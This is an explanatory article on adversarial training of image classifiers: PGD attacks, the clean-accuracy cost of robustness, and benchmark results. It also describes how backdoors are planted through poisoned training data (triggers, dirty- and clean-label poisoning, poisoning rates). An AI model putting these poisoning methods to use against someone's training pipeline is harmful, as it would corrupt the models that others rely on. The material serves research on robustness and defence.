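# Adversarial training of image classifiers: clean accuracy, robustness to PGD attacks and robustness to backdoors

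## What are adversarial training, PGD attacks and backdoor attacks?

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a set limit, to make the model err. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A change too small for a person to notice can be enough to switch the label. The standard algorithm for finding such changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). A classifier trained on PGD-altered pictures is harder to fool with new ones, but it is usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training also affects how easily an attacker can hide a backdoor in a classifier by tampering with its training data, though published experiments conflict on whether it makes this easier or harder.

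PGD is an evasion attack, which alters an input at test time and leaves training untouched. A backdoor attack makes a model output a label chosen by the attacker (the target label) whenever a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in the input. Attackers can install a backdoor in several ways, including handing over a tampered model, but adversarial training is most directly relevant to poisoning, which alters the training data. NIST, the US standards institute, lists both evasion and poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, alongside attacks on privacy. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) points out that an evasion attack usually computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas an attacker with a backdoor can choose one trigger freely and use it on any image.

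A claim that a classifier withstands an attack holds only under a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. It also holds only for the dataset tested, usually one of a few public ones. MNIST has 60,000 grey training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training images of objects and animals, each 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes. ImageNet is a far larger collection of internet photographs, and its commonly used version has a thousand classes.

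### How PGD finds a perturbation

A classifier with parameters θ has a loss L(θ, x, y), which grows as the classifier gives the correct label y of image x a lower probability. Ordinary training changes θ to lower the loss, while PGD keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

An adversarial perturbation may change an image x only by a limited amount. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, 3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The L-infinity norm measures a perturbation by the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest size that an attack or training method allows in the chosen norm.

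How much larger one perturbation is than another depends a good deal on the choice of norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a 3 × 3 block of mid-grey pixels white changes 27 numbers by 0.5 each, which gives an L-infinity size of 0.5 and an L2 size of about 2.6. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in the image by 8/255, a faint change across the whole picture, gives an L-infinity size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.7. The white block is therefore about sixteen times as large as the faint shift in L-infinity, but only about one and a half times as large in L2.

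Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack for this kind of work. In the L-infinity norm one step of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇L gives, for each number in the current image, the direction and rate at which the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, and α is the step size. 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π returns the image to the nearest allowed point if the step has carried it outside. In the L-infinity norm, the projection moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to a distance of ε. In the L2 norm, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The version of PGD in *Max-loss attack and regularized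 attack* (Chan, 2020) also clips every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1.

A two-pixel example shows how the update works. The image is x = (0.6, 0.5), and the model computes the score w·x with w = (2, −1). A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The true label is A, and the starting score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the model is correct. The loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), which rises as the score falls. Since the first weight is positive and the second negative, the attack raises the loss by lowering the first pixel and raising the second. With a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, the attack runs as follows.

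| PGD step | Image | Score | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.40 | A |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.51 | A |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.64 | A |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.80 | B |

The third step flips the label and uses up the budget, since both pixels have now moved by 0.3. A fourth step would reach (0.2, 0.9), and the projection would return it to (0.3, 0.8), so the score cannot fall any further. The attack would have failed with the same budget in the L2 norm, because a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the score by at most 0.3 times the length of w, or about 0.67, which would leave a score of 0.03.

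For a linear score, the small steps are unnecessary because one step of size 0.3 reaches the same point. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST that classified 99.2% of test images correctly, and FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. But a neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so one long step can miss perturbations that several short steps would find by recomputing the gradient each time.

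Even PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because a network's loss has many separate local maxima within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The maxima they found were far apart but had similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they grant that isolated higher maxima could exist where gradient steps do not lead.

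### A training step on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the worst loss inside the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

Here n is the number of training images, x_i is the i-th image and y_i is its label, so the objective is an average over the training set. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ_i of each image that causes the highest loss for fixed parameters. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under those perturbations. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation in 𝒮 can cause a large loss on it, whichever algorithm finds the perturbation, but this guarantee does not extend to perturbations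 outside 𝒮.

In practice, adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 8 and PGD steps of size 2, both on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. In each training step, the program takes a batch of labelled images, moves each image to a random point within the budget, and then takes seven PGD steps with the parameters frozen. It computes the loss on the altered images against their original labels and updates the parameters once by stochastic gradient descent, which moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch. The program attacks the next batch using the updated parameters, so the perturbations change as the model does. For MNIST, the recipe is 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on the scale from 0 to 1. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about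 as much work as an ordinary parameter update, so the seven-step recipe takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

The two-pixel classifier can take such a step too. PGD has moved the image to (0.3, 0.8), where the score is −0.2. One gradient step on the logistic loss at that point, with a learning rate of 1 (large, to make the effect visible), changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.16, −0.56). The score at the attacked image rises to 0.20, so the label is correct again. Since the weights have kept their signs, (0.3, 0.8) is still the worst point within the budget, and no L-infinity attack of size 0.3 can now flip this image. If the step had used the unaltered image instead, the weights would be about (2.20, −0.83) and the worst-case score just below zero, so the attack would still succeed.

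In larger models, the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do, so an update computed at the old perturbation may not reduce the new worst-case loss. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because some of their standard components make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

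The training described so far starts from scratch, with random parameter values and attacked images from the outset. A developer can also continue training a finished model on attacked images, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. Papers often use "retraining" for either procedure, which causes confusion when backdoors are involved. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early demonstration of backdoors in neural networks, uses the word both for training a digit classifier on poisoned data and for a customer's later adaptation of a finished traffic-sign model to Swedish signs. The digit classifier is trained on poisoned data from the start, whereas the traffic-sign model already contains the backdoor and the new data are clean, so the question is whether further training removes it. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues,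 2022) makes the same distinction between training a clean model on poisoned data and repairing a backdoored model afterwards, and notes that most repair methods assume a small set of clean images.

### Planting a backdoor through the training data

In *BadNets*, the attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, labels them with the target class and adds them to the training set. Training then proceeds as usual. The stamped images have little in common except the trigger, so the easiest way for the model to fit their labels is to associate the trigger with the target class.

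On MNIST, Gu and colleagues used a trigger as small as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where every genuine image is dark. They ran the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of distinct digits, making the network classify triggered images of one digit as the other. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. In another test, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made a street-sign detector classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attacker in this work is a contractor who trains and delivers the model, and can therefore adjust the training settings until the attack works. Someone who only slips images into another party's data set cannot adjust those settings.

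For a patch trigger, one that alters a small region, Gao, Wu and colleagues write the stamped image as

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

where t is the trigger pattern, ⊙ multiplies the images number by number, and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. Inside the patch the trigger replaces the image outright, and outside it nothing changes. Their standard trigger for CIFAR-10 is a 3 × 3 checkerboard.

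A whole-image trigger spreads the alteration over the entire picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the blended version:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t$$

The trigger t is now a full-size picture, such as a cartoon of Hello Kitty or a field of random noise, and α is its opacity, unrelated to the step size in PGD. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4 in the image and 0.9 in the trigger. Blending with α = 0.2 gives 0.5, while a patch over the same pixel gives 0.9. On the 0-to-1 scale, blending changes each pixel by at most α, while a patch can change a pixel by as much as 1. The same limits apply to the L-infinity norm of the change, which is the largest change to any pixel.

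Chen and colleagues also saw that the trigger can be faint in the training images, where it needs to escape notice, and stronger at test time, which makes the attack more reliable. Adding 115 blended images to the roughly 600,000 training images of a face-recognition system was enough for a success rate above 80%. Their attacker was much weaker than the contractor in *BadNets*, with no knowledge of the model and no access to the rest of the training data.

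*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a subtler whole-image trigger. It bends every poisoned image slightly with one fixed, smooth warp, which moves existing pixels without adding a pattern.

### Clean labels and dirty labels

The recipes above produce dirty-label poison, such as a picture of a frog with a checkerboard in the corner that is labelled "bird". Anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that even a crude filter helps to find such images. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images, and ranked the large set by that classifier's loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, roughly thirty times as many as a random sample of 300 would contain on average.

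In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so an image labeled "bird" that contains the trigger does show a bird. Label checks therefore don't detect the attack. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), the better clean-label attacks also get past simple statistical filters on a model's internal representations.

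Keeping the correct labels on poisoned images makes a backdoor attack weaker, because a model can classify a correctly labelled bird by its beak and feathers and has little need of the checkerboard trigger. When Turner and colleagues stamped an ordinary patch on target-class images alone, the attack mostly failed: with a quarter of the target class poisoned, it passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. To strengthen the attack, they used PGD, which is also used for evasion. Before stamping the trigger, they ran PGD on each image against a separate model. This made the bird harder for a model to recognise, though a person could still see it, so the trigger became easier to learn than the bird's own features.

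The success of a plain clean-label patch attack seems to depend on the set-up. Gao, Wu and colleagues stamped their checkerboard on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images making up 0.5% of the training set, and their ordinarily trained network classified 100% of triggered test images as the target class. A failed clean-label attack under ordinary training therefore cannot serve as the baseline for every later experiment.

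The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned, but a clean-label attacker can poison only images from the target class. In a balanced set of ten classes, 0.5% of the whole set is 5% of that class. *Narcissus* (2022) presents a clean-label attack that needs only representative examples of the target class. It reports poisoning 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks in general as needing more poison than dirty-label ones and succeeding less often. That is a fair description of simple clean-label attacks, but *Narcissus* is evidence that an attack with a well-designed trigger can succeed with very little poison.

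### Three measurements

Experiments on adversarial training and backdoors use up to three metrics. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after the images have been altered by a specified attack with a specified budget. The attack success rate is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target label. A defender wants high accuracy on both measures and a low attack success rate.

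None of the three can stand in for another. The models in this table are invented, with figures of a plausible size for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Q | 86% | 50% | 98% |
| R | 55% | 48% | 2% |

Model P is what ordinary training on clean data tends to produce. It is accurate and has no backdoor, but PGD attacks easily fool it. Model Q was adversarially trained on poisoned data and has a working backdoor. A researcher who ran only the usual robustness tests would consider Q a success, because neither clean images nor PGD perturbations contain the trigger. Model R withstands PGD about as well as Q and is unaffected by the trigger, but it misclassifies nearly half of all clean images. Its robust accuracy cannot exceed 55%, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

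Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a single budget, 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and found 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Reporting only the FGSM result would have made the network look about ten points more robust than reporting only the twenty-step PGD result.

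An attack success rate depends on which test images are counted. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, because a bird that the model labels "bird" is no evidence of a backdoor. With those images included, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have a success rate of 10% on a balanced ten-class test set. Gao, Wu and colleagues define the rate over triggered samples and don't mention an exclusion. However, several of their reported rates are close to zero for models with over 80% clean accuracy, which would hardly be possible unless they also left out the target class.

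## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 typically lowers a network's clean accuracy by about 8 to 12 percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same network. The drop is larger on CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes instead of ten, and it grows with the budget. The best current models lose less accuracy, but they are very large and train on millions of additional images.

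### The first results with PGD training

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 lowered clean accuracy on MNIST only from 99.2% to 98.8%. Their network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The trained network classified 89.3% of test images correctly under their strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD restarted 20 times.

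The CIFAR-10 classifier was a residual network, in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers, with layers ten times wider than usual. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, a loss of 7.9 points. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 45.8%, as reported above. The MNIST budget was nearly ten times as large, yet the loss there was only 0.4 points, so budgets for different datasets are not comparable. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and they remain easy to read after a change of 0.3 per pixel.

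Clean accuracy also depended on the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers, and repeatedly doubled its size. Under PGD training the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. Training on a weak attack could also reduce clean accuracy. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM images fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. They did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD.

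A more recent experiment on a smaller network found a larger loss of clean accuracy. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with standard adversarial training on ResNet-18, a residual network, and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.49% | 0% |
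| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 81.33% | 46.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.01% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 58.59% | 20.85% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.2 points, so the share of ordinary images the network gets wrong nearly triples, from 6.5% to 18.7%. On CIFAR-100 it lowers clean accuracy by 16.4 points, and the gain in robustness is less than half as large.

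### Where the figures stand now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack and also records a lower robust accuracy if another attack produces one. As of April 2026, the newest models on its CIFAR-10 list dated from 2024. The table gives four of its entries, with the lower robust accuracy where there are two. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the depth in layers and 10 means that the layers are 10 times as wide as in a basic residual network.

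| CIFAR-10 model, budget 8/255 | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-34-20, most robust entry without additional images | None | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| WideResNet-94-16, leader | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

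In the roughly seven years between the second and third rows, researchers who used only the original 50,000 images raised robust accuracy by 14 points but did not raise clean accuracy. The leading model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), is far ahead on both measures. But its training included 6,000 synthetic images for every original one, and its network is much deeper and wider. RobustBench's "extra data" column marks this model as having none because RobustBench does not count synthetic images.

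The leader is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the table, but that network is a modest one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The leader is 5.8 points below that and makes about twelve times as many errors.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the networks differ. Bunzel therefore also matched each robust model to an ordinary model of the same architecture, or of a related one where he could find no published figure. About half of the matches use a related architecture.

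| Dataset and budget | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

These averages are less precise than their decimal places imply. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections rather than retraining the networks. For WideResNet-28-10 he uses 96.0%, while RobustBench measured 94.78% for its own copy, so the choice of baseline can change a result by more than a percentage point. Many of the robust CIFAR models were also trained on extra images that were not used for their ordinary counterparts, which makes the loss look smaller than it would be with equal data. Still, the CIFAR-10 average is very close to the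 7.9-point loss that Mądry and colleagues found with a single network.

The leading robust model for CIFAR-100 has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is about 21 points below the 96.08% of the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison. The robust model is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, and the same recipe reaches 93.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

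For ImageNet, researchers usually set the perturbation budget at 4/255, half the CIFAR value. The most robust model in Bunzel's data has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 91.0% clean accuracy. The 62.12% may be too high because the model uses MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the robust accuracy of a similar model from 75.28% to 73.10%. The 91.0% comes from a list that includes models trained on very large outside image datasets, whereas 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional data. The median ordinary model on the list reaches 82.6%.

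ImageNet models have improved in both clean and robust accuracy. According to Bunzel, the mean clean accuracy of robust entries rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Measurements in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) indicate that larger networks account for only part of the improvement. One model with 23 million parameters had 73.4% clean accuracy and 49.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and another with 104 million had 74.6% and 49.6%. Of two Swin-B models, each with 88 million parameters, the 2022 version had 75.3% clean and 38.8% robust accuracy, and the 2024 version had 79.1% and 53.1%. These measurements used a sample of 1,000 images, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the 14-point difference in robust accuracy between the Swin-B models must come from how they were trained.

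Recent papers continue to report gains in both clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents a method that outperformed standard PGD training on both measures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Because PGD training is itself adversarial training, this comparison doesn't show how far the new models remain behind ordinary ones in clean accuracy.

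### The effect of the budget

Measuring how a larger training budget affects clean accuracy requires comparing models that use the same network and data but different training budgets. Changing the budget of the test attack does not help, because it has no effect on a trained model's clean accuracy. *Robustness* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a software library released with a set of trained models, provides a suitable comparison. The models below are all ResNet-50 networks, and the accuracies are rounded.

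| Dataset and norm | Training budget | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0 (ordinary training) | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.25 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1.0 | 82% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0 (ordinary training) | 76% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 62% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 8/255 | 48% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls faster as the perturbation budget grows. Raising the budget from 0 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 4 points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers it by about 9 more. On ImageNet, each additional 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points.

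Training with a larger perturbation budget does not necessarily make a model more robust to smaller attacks. When Engstrom and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 models with an L2 budget of 0.5, the model trained at 0.5 classified about 70% of images correctly and the model trained at 1.0 about 69%. A developer who expects attacks of size 0.5 would therefore lose 9 points of clean accuracy by training at 1.0 instead of 0.5, without gaining robustness to those attacks.

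The loss of clean accuracy depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation budget as well as the budget's size. The library's L-infinity model for CIFAR-10, trained at 8/255, has 87.03% clean accuracy on RobustBench, about 4 points less than the L2 model trained at 0.5. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes more than three times as large, measured in L2, as an L2 budget of 0.5 does. That fits the smaller losses Bunzel found for the L2 models.

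### Robust overfitting

The robustness a model gains in exchange for lost clean accuracy depends on when training stops. In ordinary training, a deep network can usually keep training until it fits its training images almost perfectly without getting worse on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can reduce robustness on test images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout. Shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, the model classified about 57% of test images correctly under ten-step PGD. By the end of training, this had fallen to about 49%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still decreasing.

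In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting perturbations of its training images but gets worse at resisting perturbations of new ones. Clean test accuracy does not fall in the same way, so monitoring it does not reveal the problem. Rice and colleagues found the effect on several datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both L-infinity and L2 budgets.

They recommend early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the version of the model that scores best. None of the other common remedies for overfitting they tried, such as regularization and data augmentation, did significantly better on its own. Early stopping alone matched the gains of nearly all the newer training algorithms they compared it with. Some of those algorithms may therefore have looked better than plain PGD training only because the plain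 PGD models had been trained for too long.

RobustBench includes one of their models, a WideResNet-34-20 with 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy. The entry from Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The newer model's robust accuracy is 9 points higher and its clean accuracy about 2 points lower, although its network is also twice as wide. Researchers now commonly report the best checkpoint instead of the last one. *Robust Alignment*, for example, reports the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

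### Unequal losses across classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, examined a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in every class. Clean accuracy was 93% for cars and 65% for cats, while robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 67% for cars and 17% for cats. Ordinary training produced no comparable gap in clean accuracy.

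Cats do worse on both clean accuracy and robustness, so their loss of clean accuracy is not offset by extra robustness. For someone who needs a classifier to recognise one class, the figures for that class are more useful than the average, since its loss may be much smaller or larger than an overall loss of 10 points.

Uneven errors can also distort measurements of backdoors. If a model without a backdoor often mistakes cats for dogs, and an experimenter chooses "dog" as the target label, those mistakes count towards the attack success rate. A 19% error rate spread evenly over nine wrong labels would give a success rate of about 2% without a backdoor. The success rate could be considerably higher for a pair of classes that the model tends to confuse.

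### The cost of adversarial fine-tuning

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured how much clean accuracy an already accurate model loses in adversarial fine-tuning. Their main experiment used ViT-B, a transformer-based image classifier that was pretrained on ImageNet and reached 96.26% on CIFAR-10 before any adversarial training. They fine-tuned it for 40 epochs, or passes through the training set, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

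They compared three ways of doing so. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. LoRA freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them in the form of a low-rank matrix. Their own sparse method runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the parameters with the largest gradients on attacked images, then updates only those.

| Method | Parameters trained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Peak memory | Time for 40 epochs |
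|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% | 6.55 GiB | 4.86 hours |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% | 6.13 GiB | 7.08 hours |
| Sparse | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% | 5.58 GiB | 4.84 hours |

Full fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 11.2 points, within the range for adversarial training from scratch. LoRA and the sparse method, which leave most of the original model unchanged, lowered it more, by 16.8 and 13.7 points respectively. With fewer parameters free to change, the model is less able to fit the clean images while it learns to resist attacks.

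The choice of parameters made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues updated a random 5% instead, clean accuracy dropped to 52.32% and accuracy under twenty-step PGD to 11.92%. Selecting parameters by their gradients on clean images gave a clean accuracy of 54.33%, little better than random selection.

The sparse method did less well on other models and datasets. On two other transformers, ViT-S and Swin-B, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.1 and 2.7 points below that of full fine-tuning, compared with the gap of about 1 point that the paper describes. Full fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy more on harder data, by 22 points with ViT-B on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, LoRA lowered clean accuracy by 25 points, to 55.53%, and reached only 4.89% under AutoAttack.

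The training loss also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which has separate terms for accuracy on clean images and stability under attack, and with MART, which gives more weight to images the model gets wrong. TRADES produced 86.24% clean and 41.38% robust accuracy, while MART produced 75.91% and 44.73%. MART was therefore about 10 points less accurate on clean images but 3 points more accurate under attack.

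None of the three methods reduces the computation in each training step by much. Each step still runs PGD, and the sparse method computes all the gradients before discarding most of them, so it saves memory but almost no time. Fine-tuning saves computation mainly because it needs fewer steps. Wang and colleagues used 40 epochs, while Rice and colleagues trained from scratch for 200. That comparison excludes the computation needed to train the original model, which matters to a developer who does not already have one.

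Wang and colleagues did not adversarially train the same networks from scratch, so their results cannot show which route gives the better model. An earlier experiment suggests that the starting point matters. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, took a network already adversarially trained on a small-image version of ImageNet and adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists the result at 87.11% clean and 54.92% robust accuracy. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained from scratch has practically the same clean accuracy, 87.14%, but its robust accuracy is 11 points lower. The fine-tuned network was trained on many more images, so the gain may come from the ImageNet data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

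## Why does robustness cost accuracy, and can the cost be avoided?

Researchers give two main explanations for the loss of clean accuracy. The first is that accurate classifiers rely on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, so a robust classifier has to give up useful information. If so, the loss would remain even with unlimited training data. The second is that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but current methods cannot learn one from the available images. Training on many millions of generated images has recovered much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, which favours the second explanation. The first probably accounts for part of the remaining loss, because a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what a picture shows.

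### A problem in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

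The strong feature equals the label with probability p. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label.

Suppose d = 100, η = 0.2 and p = 0.95. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy, while a single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of all 100 weak features, however, has the right sign 97.7% of the time. Its mean is still 0.2 times the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√100 = 0.1, so the mean is two standard deviations from zero.

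An L-infinity attack of size 0.4 can move every weak feature by 0.4 against the label. This shifts the mean of their average from 0.2y to −0.2y, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the attack cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this sign keeps its 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit for every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an attack of size 2η or more is at most

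$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

In the proof, an attack of size 2η gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct strong feature therefore looks just like an unattacked input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature, so any answer the classifier gives is right for one and wrong for the other. Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs with a correct strong feature, and e₂ its error rate on clean inputs with a wrong one. Its clean error is pe₁ + (1 − p)e₂, and its accuracy under this attack is (1 − p)e₁ + pe₂. Since p is at least one half, the accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

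With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The table applies the limit to three classifiers in the worked example. The third combines the sign of the strong feature with the weak features to maximize clean accuracy.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack of size 0.4 | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
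| Average of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 43.2% |
| Best combination for clean inputs | 99.2% | 9.8% | 15.4% |

Adversarial training produces the result in the first row of the table. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in a slightly easier version of the problem with η at least 4/√d, a linear classifier trained on attacked inputs puts no weight on the weak features. Its clean accuracy is p, while ordinary training would give more than 99%. More data cannot close this gap, because the proof already assumes the learner knows the distribution exactly.

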